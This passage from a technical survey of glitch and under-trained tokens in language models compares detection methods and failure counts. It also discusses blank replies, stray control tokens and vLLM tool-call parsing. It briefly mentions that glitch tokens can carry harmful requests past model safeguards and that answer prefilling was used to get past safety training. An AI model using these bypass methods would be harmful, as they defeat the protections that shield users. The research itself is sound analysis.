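Counts can also differ between models with the same vocabulary. Gemma 2B has about four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R has about four times as many as Command R+. The larger model in each pair fails less often, so even this strict check depends partly on how well the model copies.

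Many of the confirmed tokens reflect how someone prepared a text collection. Gemma's include words with the long *s* of old German printing and the phrase "stock photos" in several languages. In the Yi model from 01.AI, tokens such as "nConsequently" suggest that a program mishandled the line break before the word. More surprisingly, GPT-2's tab and carriage return characters both appear untrained. The developers may have removed these characters from the training text, but prompts that users paste in can still contain them.

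### A quiz on every token

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, identified glitch tokens from the models' replies, without using the weights. They went through the vocabularies of seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 2, and set three tasks for each token: repeat the string, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. Each prompt contained three solved examples and the beginning of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string". A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the tasks.

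The result was 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4.3% of the 182,517 entries across three vocabularies. The paper is inconsistent about how these tokens were identified. According to its introduction, they were found with the repetition task, but according to its description of the method, a token had to fail only one of the three tasks.

Three of the researchers then sorted the wrong replies into five categories. The shares below are the lowest and highest among the seven models.

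| Category | Example | Share of repetition failures | Share of spelling failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | "wurden" came back as "werden" | 1.91–27.25% | 26.32–47.41% |
| Incapability | GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word | 0–0.98% | 0–2.65% |
| Hallucinatory completion | " davidjl" came back as "justice" | 0.78–15.53% | 3.28–17.99% |
| Question repetition | "BundleOrNil" brought back only the opening words of the answer | 16.22–27.83% | 17.65–35.24% |
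| Random characters | "]!=" came back as "]=!=" | 29.74–80.22% | 7.58–46.77% |

Wrong answers to the length task all went into hallucinatory completion, so that category accounts for 100% of the failures there.

Refusals fall under the incapability category, which is empty for six of the seven models. For GPT-4, it holds 0.98% of the repetition failures and 2.65% of the spelling failures. These shares are probably lower than they would be in a normal conversation, because Li and colleagues began each answer with a phrase like "Of course!" to get past the models' safety training. The category also mixes different problems. GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word reflects policy, not an inability to read a token. Another of its replies states that the string provided is empty, which is a case of ignored input.

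No category covers blank replies. The nearest is question repetition, which includes cases where the model wrote "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" and then stopped. That reply contains text, but a caller who wanted only the string would regard it as empty. Question repetition also includes at least one more case of ignored input, in which GPT-4 was asked to spell "ContainerGap" but answered that the question contained no string and asked the user to provide one. Ignored input is spread over two categories that also contain other things, so its share can't be calculated from the published figures.

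Glitch tokens also made replies longer, with an average of 198.56 tokens when length was unlimited, compared with 59.34 for normal tokens. That average gives no sign that blank replies were common, but it doesn't rule them out, because a few very long, repetitive replies could produce it.

### GlitchHunter and GlitchMiner

Testing every token is slow, so Li and colleagues looked for a shortcut. They had noticed that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, as Rumbelow and Watkins had found by accident a year earlier. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into many small clusters. It then tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster, discards the clusters in which no tested token fails, and repeats the process on the remaining tokens until there are no more clusters to discard.

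On eight open models this took between 41 and 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing the full vocabulary. Li and colleagues report that 99.44% of the tokens the method returned were glitch tokens by their definition, and that it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens (its recall). Their baseline, a random half of each vocabulary, should also contain about half of the glitch tokens, but they report a recall of 39.27% for it. Something is wrong with the totals, so the recall figures are safer for ranking methods than as absolute values.

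Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for uncertainty instead. (Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) published the method at the AAAI conference, but the numbers here come from the earlier preprint.) They ask the model to repeat a token, supply the start of the answer, and measure how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$. The measure is entropy:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t).$$

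Entropy is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token, as when copying an ordinary word. After a glitch token, the probability is usually spread over many candidates, so the entropy is higher. Glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models that Wu and colleagues examined.

Measuring it for the whole vocabulary would be as slow as the full quiz, so GlitchMiner estimates it. The search starts from one token $t_0$, for which it computes the entropy and its gradient, meaning how the entropy would change if the token's embedding moved slightly in any direction. From these it estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

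$$\hat{H}(t) \approx H(t_0) + \nabla_e H(t_0)^{\top}(e_t - e_{t_0}).$$

The search tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one whose actual entropy is highest, and repeats from there. A straight-line estimate is reliable only over short distances, and Wu and colleagues found that the search performed worse with a wider neighbourhood.

A token counts as a glitch token here only if it fails three different repetition prompts. GlitchMiner found an average of 980.1 glitch tokens among the first 2,000 tokens it selected, a modest gain over the 885.6 found by Land and Bartolo's ranking. Their ranking did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B, however. All or nearly all of the first 1,000 tokens each method tried on that model failed, which adds to the suspicion that a 2% cut-off is too low for the Qwen family.

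A search guided by uncertainty may also be slow to find tokens for which the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. For example, ChatGPT consistently replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", probably with low entropy.

GlitchHunter found only 93 failures in its first 2,000 tokens on average. For Llama-2-7B-chat it found 126, although Li and colleagues had reported about 1,494 correct detections and no false ones for that model. The two papers use the same tool but define failure differently. If the model repeats a token correctly but can't count its letters, one paper counts the token as a correct detection and the other counts it as a false alarm. GlitchHunter also doesn't rank the tokens it returns, so a score based on the first 2,000 puts it at a disadvantage.

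### GlitchQuiz on ten models

The largest recent counts come from GlitchQuiz, which Tang, Qi and colleagues presented in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (USENIX Security, 2026). They focus mainly on safety and report that glitch tokens can get harmful requests past the protections of many models. They informed nine providers. GlitchQuiz uses the same kinds of task as Li and colleagues (repetition, spelling and length) with a wider range of prompts.

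In the *GlitchPatch* preprint, Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models on repetition, spelling and length tasks. The repetition task requires an exact match, byte for byte. The spelling task requires every character in the right order, and the length task requires the correct number of characters. The model always picks its most likely next token and may write up to 64 tokens. A token that fails any of these tasks counts as a glitch token.

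They also published the counts for narrower definitions. Expressed as percentages of each vocabulary, they look like this:

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task | Share of failing tokens that fail only on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.80% | 9.55% | 11.86% | 19.51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.84% | 10.52% | 12.38% | 15.05% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.00% | 9.89% | 12.50% | 20.86% |
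| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.88% | 10.99% | 13.20% | 16.72% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.29% | 11.28% | 13.75% | 17.99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.43% | 10.93% | 14.20% | 23.02% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 8.61% | 12.36% | 15.80% | 21.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.15% | 12.93% | 17.17% | 24.73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.95% | 13.41% | 18.42% | 27.20% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 9.56% | 13.75% | 19.50% | 29.49% |

Mistral-7B has the smallest vocabulary, at 32,000 entries, but the highest failure rate, so a large vocabulary alone does not explain a high count.

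### Where the difference comes from

Two vocabularies appear in enough of these studies for a direct comparison. Li and colleagues don't give a total number of failing tokens for each model, but it can be estimated from their evaluation. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the estimate is about 1,800 or 2,300, depending on which of their inconsistent figures is used.

| Definition of failure | Llama 2 7B (32,000 entries) | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B (128,256 entries) |
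|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on all three prompts, top 2% tested (Land and Bartolo) | 20 | 556 |
| Fails three repetition prompts, first 2,000 tokens tested (Wu and colleagues) | 532 | 1,164 |
| Fails the quiz (Li and colleagues) | about 1,800–2,300 | no figure |
| Fails repetition (Tang and colleagues) | no figure | 11,733 |
| Fails any of three tasks (Tang and colleagues) | no figure | 22,026 |

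The models in each column share a vocabulary, but some are base models and others can follow instructions. That can hardly explain a 40-fold difference in the right-hand column or a roughly 100-fold difference in the left-hand one.

The choice of tasks explains only part of the gap. Without the spelling and length tasks, the total for Llama 3.1 8B drops from 22,026 to 11,733, which is still 21 times Land and Bartolo's figure. Most of the remaining gap must come from how strict the repetition tests are. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a similar token 45%, and always picks the most likely token, it will write the wrong one and GlitchQuiz will record a failure. The same token passes Land and Bartolo's test because 40% is far above their threshold. Their prompts also show the model the answer many times, while the GlitchQuiz prompt is just a request for the string.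 Tang and colleagues also test tokens with incomplete characters, which Land and Bartolo exclude.

Even the same three tasks can give very different results. The figures from Li and colleagues imply that 2.6% to 3.2% of the tokens in Mistral-7B-Instruct's vocabulary fail. Tang and colleagues found that 19.50% failed in version 0.2 of that model, or 9.56% with the repetition task alone. The two groups may have used different releases, but Li and colleagues also put solved examples before every question, which probably helped the model a good deal.

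Some failures on the quiz have little to do with rare tokens. A model receives a token's ID rather than its letters, so to spell a word it must have learned from its training text which letters belong to that ID, and people rarely write words out letter by letter. GPT-3.5-turbo spelled the common word "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", and Llama 2 13B spelled the Italian *marzo* as "m-a-r-c-h-o".

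A prompt's punctuation can add false positives. Li and colleagues put single quotation marks around each string, and between 36% and 48% of the glitch tokens they found in OpenAI's models consist only of punctuation and symbols. Some of these may have merged with the quotation marks before the model received them.

Li and colleagues also counted how often their glitch tokens occur in three collections of chat and instruction data. On average, these tokens made up between 2.09% and 3.39% of all tokens. A few tokens too common to be under-trained may account for much of that share.

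The length task is the most doubtful of the three, and between 15.05% and 29.49% of the tokens on the GlitchQuiz lists failed only that task. Tang and colleagues respond that at least 80% of the tokens in every vocabulary pass it. They argue that far more would fail if models were simply bad at counting characters, so the failures must be largely specific to the tokens.

Their own counts make this less convincing. The two Llama 3.1 models share a vocabulary, as do the two Gemma 4 models, so in each pair the larger model faces the same tokens as the smaller one. The number of tokens that fail only on length drops from 5,447 to 2,390 for Llama and from 13,135 to 6,485 for Gemma, in other words by about half. Failures on the repetition task drop by only 14% and 7%. The length failures therefore seem to depend heavily on the model's ability, while the repetition failures persist whatever the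 size of the model, as one would expect if they came from the tokens themselves. (Splitting a token into smaller ones cures most failures of all three kinds, but it would also help a model that merely can't see the letters inside a common word.)

Another result supports Tang and colleagues. They searched four standard English-language benchmarks for the failing tokens and found at least one in only 1.9% of the questions. If failure were unrelated to frequency, almost every question would contain a token from a list that covers an eighth or more of the vocabulary. Most tokens on the GlitchQuiz lists must therefore be rare in English text. They are not necessarily under-trained, because large vocabularies include many tokens for other languages and scripts, which an English benchmark would not contain either.

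### No rate for blank replies or errors

None of these counts measures how often a token leads to an empty output, an API error or a schema violation. Land and Bartolo generate three tokens and record a single probability. If the model's first choice is the end token, their test records only that the target token was improbable. They also tried a few prompts on closed models, and one token appeared to end GPT-4o's reply immediately. These prompts show that a token can end a reply early, but not how often it happens.

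Tang and colleagues apply GlitchQuiz without sorting failures by symptom, so a blank reply, a refusal and a wrong word all count as failures. API errors and schema violations also depend on the software around the model, which tests of the model alone leave out.

In the preprint, Tang and colleagues also tested the failing tokens in more realistic tasks. For each of five models, they drew 2,000 of these tokens at random and used each one in a question about something whose name contains the token, in a sentence to copy word for word, and as an identifier in a piece of code. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Average accuracy was 43.7% on the questions, 39.5% on the copying and 52.6% on the code.

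Unlike most requests, these tasks depend on the token in question. In the benchmarks, 489 questions contained a failing token that Tang and colleagues could replace with smaller tokens. Replacing it changed whether the model's answer was correct on seven of these questions, correcting five answers and making two wrong.

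## GPT-4o and Mistral Large: rare tokens that end a reply or produce control tokens

In Land and Bartolo's tests of closed models, GPT-4o seemed to end its reply by producing an end-of-text token when the prompt contained the token 頃. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral AI, occasionally replied with what look like the names of control tokens, [TOOL_CALLS] and [control_331].

The evidence for both observations is limited. Land and Bartolo had no access to either model's weights, so they could only put suspect tokens into prompts and read the replies. They do not say how many times they tried each prompt, so the 頃 result could come from a single call. Their appendix shows one conversation per example, none with GPT-4o.

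A single call is weak evidence of how often a token causes a blank reply, because a token that blanks only 5% of replies would still do so on the first try one time in twenty. If we rule out any rate that would produce the observed result less than one time in twenty, three blanks in three calls would rule out rates below about 37%, and ten in ten would rule out rates below about 74%.

GPT-4o also returned blank replies for reasons other than rare tokens. In autumn 2024, developers using it through Microsoft's Azure service described conversations in which it didn't reply to "1" or "1.", but gave the expected answer when they followed up with "hello?". The digit 1 is a common token. It's hard to rule out a similar fault as the cause of the blank replies to 頃 without testing an ordinary character in the same prompt.

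頃 is also an odd candidate for an undertrained token, because it is common in Japanese. It means roughly "around the time of" and appears in phrases such as 子供の頃 ("in childhood"). If its token really lacks training, it may be a leftover fragment of longer tokens, like *entucky*. This is a guess, and checking it would require OpenAI's training data.

### From the end token to a blank reply

If the effect is real and the server samples the end token first, it stops and records the usual stop reason, "stop" at OpenAI or "end_turn" at Anthropic. The visible text doesn't include the end token, so the caller receives a success code, an empty string and a very low output token count.

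How often this happens depends on the end token's probability at the first position and on the temperature. Take a prompt after which the end token has a probability of 0.6 and four other tokens have 0.1 each. At temperature 1 the server samples from these probabilities as they stand, so 60% of calls return a blank reply. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, and every reply is blank. Any other temperature $T$ changes each probability $p_i$ to

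$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

The table applies this to the example and to a second prompt. After the second prompt, the end token has a probability of 0.3, one other token has 0.4 and three more have 0.1 each.

| Temperature | Blank replies, end token at 0.6 | Blank replies, end token at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 32% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 38% | 26% |

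Testers often use temperature 0 to make their results repeatable. With the second prompt, they would see no blank replies at that setting, although users at temperature 1 would get one in almost a third of their calls. The top_p setting also matters. In the first example, a top_p of 0.5 makes every reply blank even at temperature 1, because the end token alone has more than half of the probability.

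At temperature 1, a caller with the first prompt would need 2.5 attempts on average to get some text, while at temperature 0 retrying should change nothing. Anthropic advises against sending an empty reply back unmodified and suggests adding a new user message such as "Please continue" as a last resort. That advice addresses empty replies caused by the structure of the conversation. If a token in the prompt were the cause, it would still be there after the extra message.

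A model can also fail to produce the end token. In *Gemini Flash(thinking)/Pro end with meaningless character when temperature is 0*, Long_Peng described an answer from Google's Gemini Flash that ended in whitespace and ran to more than 61,000 tokens. A server at temperature 0 always picks the most likely token, so it would never pick the end token if that token always ranked second.

None of this explains why a rare token in the prompt should make the end token likely. When a user asks for a repetition, the model can hardly produce an under-trained token, so other tokens must receive the probability. The end token could be one of them, especially if the prompt asks for the string alone. If the model gets no usable information from the token's input embedding, it has nothing to repeat, and an empty reply would follow the instruction quite well.

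A test of DeepSeek's models from January 2025 shows that this kind of prompt, which seems to invite a blank reply, can easily produce a wrong word instead. Willison quotes the prompt in a note titled *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*. The system message is "Repeat the requested string and nothing else", and the user's message supplies the token in quotation marks. The failures he picks out are substitutions, with the models variously taking " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. The catalogue he discusses, which has the same title, adds that the reasoning model R1 was unusually willing to invent new strings, such as "lcmriday", which is three tokens long.

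### A tool-call token without a tool call

A stray TOOL_CALLS control token could cause more trouble than a blank reply because other software acts on it. In the format Mistral AI describes, the token introduces a tool call. The caller runs the requested function and returns the result, and the model then writes its answer.

It isn't certain that Mistral Large sampled this token. Mistral AI stresses that its newer tokenizers work with control tokens as IDs and not as strings, but the reply shows only text. The model may have produced one control token that the server printed by name, or it may have spelled out the name in ordinary tokens. The token IDs would show which happened, and anyone can read those in an open-weight model. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one of the open-weight models listed in Mistral AI's *Tokenization*, also has control tokens and would be a good model to test for the same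 behaviour.

The other reply, control_331, is harder to explain. Its name suggests a spare slot, and an unused slot should be among the least likely tokens for a model to produce. Mistral AI may have used the slot in training, or the model may have spelled out this name too.

No published case shows a rare token in a prompt leading to a stray tool-call token that then misled a client program. What such a token would do is therefore an inference, but server code makes it a fairly detailed one. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, includes a parser that extracts tool calls from the output of Mistral models. In version 0.14.0, the parser splits a complete reply wherever it finds the marker and treats each later piece as a possible call. Its treatment of a marker with no proper call after it depends on the version of the Mistral tokenizer:

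| Model's output | Tokenizers before v11 | Tokenizers from v11 |
|---|---|---|
| The marker alone | No call, blank text | Marked as a tool call, empty list of calls, no text |
| "Hello", then the marker | No call, blank text | Marked as a tool call, empty list of calls, text "Hello" |
| The marker, then "Sorry" | No call, text "Sorry" | Marked as a tool call, empty list of calls, no text |
| The marker twice | The parser raises an error | Marked as a tool call, empty list of calls, no text |

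With the older tokenizers, "Hello" disappears because the parser's fallback returns only the text after the marker. According to a comment in the code, this "should not happen if the model is trained correctly". With the newer tokenizers, the developers chose to return badly formatted calls as calls, so that the attempt is in the model's context on the next turn. But the parser also skips every piece without an opening brace, so it can mark a reply as a tool call with an empty list of calls.

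If the server takes its stop reason from that mark, the caller gets "tool_calls" with nothing to run. A program that reads the first call without checking whether the list is empty will crash. Other programs use a loop. Anthropic's sample code for tools, for example, checks the stop reason, runs the requested tools, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. With no tools to run, a loop of this design would repeat the request without adding any results, possibly without end.

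When the server streams a reply, sending it piece by piece, the same version of vLLM looks for the marker's token ID instead of its text. If the model spelled out the marker in ordinary tokens, vLLM would therefore pass it through as text in a streamed reply but treat it as a tool call in a complete one. After a genuine marker, the code for newer tokenizers collects all further text as the function's name and holds it back until an opening brace arrives, so the user never sees an apology that the model writes instead of a function call.

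vLLM had rewritten this parser by June 2026, so these results apply to the older code only. Another server program, vllm-mlx, guards against a related problem. Its parser ignores a marker inside a quoted argument, because splitting the text there would let untrusted output forge a second call.

There are documented failures close to this one, though none starts with a rare token in the prompt. In July 2026 a user reported in *tool_choice* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, produced special tokens while the server was forcing it to make a tool call. The constrained-decoding software had no rule for them. Some requests ended in a server error with code 500, and more complex ones hung until the caller gave up. The log confirms that the software rejected the tokens and the server then ended the request, while the explanation is the user's own. (OpenAI's gpt-oss models have caused server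 errors too, when the server could not parse a reply.)

A log in *Multiple tools with Mistral Large 2411*, a thread on vLLM's forum, shows the Mistral parser failing on a reply from a later version of Mistral Large. The user had supplied tools and blamed inconsistent escaping of special characters in the JSON, so the reply was probably a real tool call in a bad format. The mismatch also occurs in reverse. In *Function call with finish_reason of stop*, users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o complained that when a request required the model to use a tool, replies with a real tool call had the stop reason "stop". A client that relied on the stop reason would have missed those calls.

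### The missing byte in StarCoder2

StarCoder2's tokenizer replaces the byte 0xF1 with an end-of-text token, so the stray control token ends up in the prompt instead of the reply. The tokenizer probably substitutes that token for anything it cannot encode.

Few users will run into this. In UTF-8, 0xF1 is the first byte of code points U+40000 to U+7FFFF, and Unicode has not assigned characters to any of them. In Latin-1, an older encoding, the same byte stands for ñ, but a program that reads a Latin-1 file correctly converts ñ to two other bytes before the tokenizer receives it. The byte is most likely to appear in corrupted files, random test data or deliberate attacks.

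If an end-of-text token does turn up in a prompt, it has a different effect from one in a reply. The server checks for the end token only among the tokens it samples, so one in the prompt does not stop generation. But the model has learned from its training data that this token separates unrelated documents. Suppose a user pastes a file with the character U+40000 in the middle. The tokenizer turns the first of the character's four bytes (F1 80 80 80) into an end-of-text token and leaves the other three as fragments. The model may then treat the first half of the file as a finished document and continue only from the second half. The user would find part of the input ignored, but would not get a blank reply or an error. This too is a prediction from how the token works.

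ChatGPT users have seen an end-of-text marker disappear after typing it. The LessWrong post *… is a vanishing text?*, whose full title begins with the marker, describes a prompt in which the marker was visible at first and then vanished. Its author suspected that OpenAI's servers replace the marker with an empty string, and that the marker was a glitch token OpenAI had deactivated. The first idea is plausible, since OpenAI has good reason to strip control tokens from user text. The second is less plausible, because a token that separates documents occurs throughout the training data and so is not rare.

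### Reports from 2025 and 2026

No well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 shows a single rare character or token causing a current model to return a blank reply. Many reports describe blank replies, but most involve ordinary prompts.

In *Intermittent "STOP" without tool_calls in gemini-2.5-flash using LangChain*, a developer describes calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ended with the normal stop reason and zero output tokens. The same query and system prompt sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Nothing in the developer's report suggests that an unusual token was the cause, and the failures occurred when the model was supposed to call a tool. The intermittency doesn't rule out a token, though, because an end-token probability between 0 and 1 would also make the calls fail only some of the time.

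Tobias (2025) received a blank reply from GPT-5-nano to the prompt "hi this is a test", after the model had used more than 800 tokens on reasoning. According to the accepted answer to Tobias's question, small GPT-5 models may return reasoning without a message, more often when the token limit is low or the reasoning effort is high. A refusal can also leave a reply blank, as happened with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

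The closest match to 頃 is a developer's comparison of two spellings of dorayaki, a Japanese pancake filled with bean paste. With no other instructions in the prompt, GPT-4.1 on Azure gave a complete reply to ドラ焼き but an incomplete one to どら焼き. The spellings differ only in the script of the first two characters, so a token-level cause is possible. The comparison doesn't include token IDs or repeated trials, and the reply to どら焼き was incomplete rather than blank.

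Users have also made DeepSeek's reasoning model write control tokens by asking it to think about them. In one conversation it wrote the token that closes its reasoning, and the chat page showed the rest of the reasoning as the answer. In others it wrote the end token, and the reply stopped before the answer began. These conversations show that a control token in a model's output can cut off a reply, but the prompts asked about control tokens directly, and both tokens are common in such a model's training.

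## GPT-5 in 2025: wrong answers to tokens found through an open model

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's weights, so nobody outside the company can search them for under-trained tokens as Land and Bartolo did with open models. But in August 2025, OpenAI released two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. A month later, Finke used those weights to pick out suspicious tokens and then tried them on GPT-5 through the API (*What does GPT-OSS tell us about OpenAI's training data?*).

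This works because the models split text in almost the same way. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the gpt-oss tokenizer extends o200k, the vocabulary of GPT-4o, with control tokens for a new message format. It has 201,088 tokens in total. GPT-5 also uses o200k, so ordinary text that is a single token in gpt-oss is a single token in GPT-5. Each model has its own embeddings, but if OpenAI trained both models on similar text, a token that was rare in one model's training data was probably rare in the other's.

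Finke's opening example is ауааԥсыра, which means "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat it, GPT-5 wrote ആളുകൾ, which apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. Since the two words are similar only in meaning, GPT-5 had probably learned roughly what the token means, and may have had trouble writing it rather than reading it.

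### Long embeddings where earlier work found short ones

Finke measured the length (norm) of every input embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens formed a separate group with norms around 2. Most are reserved slots or bytes that never occur in UTF-8, as Land and Bartolo's work would predict. The exception is token 20373, whose five bytes don't form valid text. Finke suggests it mixes two text encodings. A simpler explanation is that these are the last five of the six bytes of 澳门, the Chinese name for Macau, which would make the token a leftover fragment like *entucky*.

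*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applied a different weight-based score to gpt-oss-120b and also found reserved entries among the lowest scores. It flagged 9,819 tokens (4.88% of the vocabulary) as suspect because they scored more than two standard deviations below the average, but a low score alone doesn't confirm that the model fails on a token.

Users can hardly type a reserved slot or a stray byte, so the short embeddings were little use for testing GPT-5. The tokens that caused trouble had long embeddings. The longest belong to common English tokens such as " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7), but among tokens with non-ASCII characters, the longest belong to pieces of Abkhaz and to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites. One such phrase, 这里只有精品 (roughly "only fine things here"), has a norm of 212.4. These embeddings also lie far from the average of the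 table, unlike those of the odd tokens in GPT-J.

Finke was puzzled, because weight decay should have shrunk the rows of unused tokens. These tokens were probably rare but not unused. When Finke asked GPT-5 about 毛片免费观看 ("watch explicit videos for free"), it identified the text as Chinese, connected it with watching something and listed some of the characters, which it could not have done if the token had never appeared in its training data.

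The optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates, may be one reason a rare token would have a longer embedding than most common ones. Adam, a popular optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. When a token appears after a long absence, its recent gradients are close to zero, so even a small gradient produces a large step. OpenAI hasn't said which optimizer it used, so this is only a guess.

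One reader objected that an embedding's norm mixes many causes, and that Finke's argument about weight decay assumes separate tables for input and output. The model card settles the second point. It gives 1.16 billion parameters for the two tables together, and each embedding has 2,880 numbers, so

$$2 \times 201{,}088 \times 2{,}880 \approx 1.16 \text{ billion}.$$

The tables are therefore separate. OpenAI doesn't state whether it applied weight decay to them, so the 936 short rows may have kept their starting values.

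The first point is valid, but it has limited effect on the findings because Finke used the norms only to choose candidates and then tested them with prompts. The bigger problem is that Finke didn't test Chinese tokens with average norms for comparison. Without that comparison, the experiment can show that many high-norm tokens fail, but not how much better ranking by norm is than choosing tokens at random.

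### Fifty tokens, four calls each

For the main experiment, Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one into English and name its language. To save money, Finke gave each model only four attempts per token. "Japanese" also counted as correct, since a few of the strings could be either Chinese or Japanese. As a control, Finke gave the same strings to Claude 4, which always answered correctly.

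The published table has 49 rows. It marks whether a model was right in all four calls, in two or three, in one, or in none. Adding up the marks gives this:

| Model | Right in all 4 calls | In 2 or 3 | In 1 | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

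GPT-5 answered correctly in 94 to 104 of 196 calls, or about half, and GPT-5 mini in about a fifth. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because gpt-oss-20b did better than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 nano did better than GPT-5 mini.

The open models' results are a fairly good guide to GPT-5's. Of the 19 tokens on which GPT-5 failed every time, gpt-oss-120b failed every time on 15. The two models agreed less on successes, with gpt-oss-120b always right on only 8 of the 18 tokens that GPT-5 always translated. Someone looking for failures in GPT-5 could therefore prompt gpt-oss first, which costs little, and pay for GPT-5 calls only with the tokens that gpt-oss gets wrong.

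Four calls are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By the one-in-twenty standard used above for GPT-4o, four failures rule out only success rates above about 53%, and four successes rule out only rates below about 47%. The string 彩神争霸邀请码, an invitation code for a lottery site, appears in two rows of the table. GPT-5 was right two or three times in one row and never in the other. If its true success rate were 30%, two sets of four calls would differ in this way about one time in six. The rows may also be for two tokens that differ only by a leading space. Finke's list of norms has such a space before 北京赛车怎么, a phrase about a betting game, but the table of results omits it.

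Finke interprets a correct answer as evidence that the string was in the training data, and a wrong one as a sign that it probably wasn't. The norms are evidence against the second inference. 彩娱乐彩票, another lottery phrase, has a norm of 207.7, about a hundred times that of the tokens gpt-oss was never trained on. Both gpt-oss models still failed on it in every call, so a model can fail to give a token's meaning even after training on it.

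Frequency does seem to matter, though. The GPT models tended to get a string right more often if it turned up more often in a GitHub search (rank correlation 0.448). Finke thought GitHub might be one source of the strings, because it hosts both spam and lists of phrases for content filters to block. But Finke acknowledges that a string with many hits on GitHub may simply be common across the web.

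### The spam in o200k

These strings had been in OpenAI's vocabulary for more than a year. Soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, the researcher Tianle Cai posted a list of the model's long Chinese tokens. The longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch", according to an MIT Technology Review report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Experts told the magazine that OpenAI had probably not cleaned its data well enough. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine's questions.

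In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of native speakers classify the tokens with more than two Chinese characters. A token counted as polluted if its text was undesirable, uncommon or useless in ordinary Chinese. The panel labelled 773 of the tokens (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 for online gambling and 219 for adult content. The older vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had no polluted tokens.

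That difference makes GPT-4 Turbo a better control than Claude 4, because it comes from the same company as GPT-5 and can receive the same strings split into several ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models, all older than GPT-5, to repeat and explain polluted and normal Chinese tokens, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the explanations.

| Model | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens |
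|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% | 91.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.1% | 60.3% | 81.8% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo repeated every polluted string, so the strings aren't hard to copy. Explaining the gambling slang is harder, even without a token problem, and GPT-4 Turbo lost 13.9 points on that task, while GPT-4o lost 44.3. If the slang is equally hard for both models, about 30 points of GPT-4o's loss come from something else, most likely the tokens.

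Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strings were common in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, but absent from the later stages that teach it to answer questions. In mC4, a public collection of web text, they found a Chinese news page with spam at the top and bottom. One lottery phrase, 大发快三, appeared on it 67 times. Text like this would teach a model which spam phrases usually follow each other, but little about what they mean. The idea isn't proven, but it would explain how gpt-oss could have long embeddings for strings it can't translate.

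Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam OpenAI had collected. Byte-pair encoding tends to give frequent strings lower IDs, and the name of one Japanese adult-film actress has a lower ID than 您好, a polite "hello". They estimate from this that the name was about 2.6 times as frequent as the greeting. When they added web pages about her to an open text collection, so that the pages made up 0.5% of it, and built a new vocabulary, her name got ID 181,497, close to its ID of 185,946 in o200k. They treat this as an estimate of GPT-4o's training data, but token IDs reflect only the tokenizer's data, which may differ from the model's.

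### A successful request with the wrong answer

ChatGPT's evasive or insulting replies in 2023 at least hinted that something had gone wrong, but GPT-5's Malayalam word doesn't. Finke doesn't list the stop reasons, but a complete reply of this kind would normally arrive with a success code, the stop reason "stop" and an unremarkable token count. It would also pass a schema check, since ആളുകൾ is a valid string for a JSON field.

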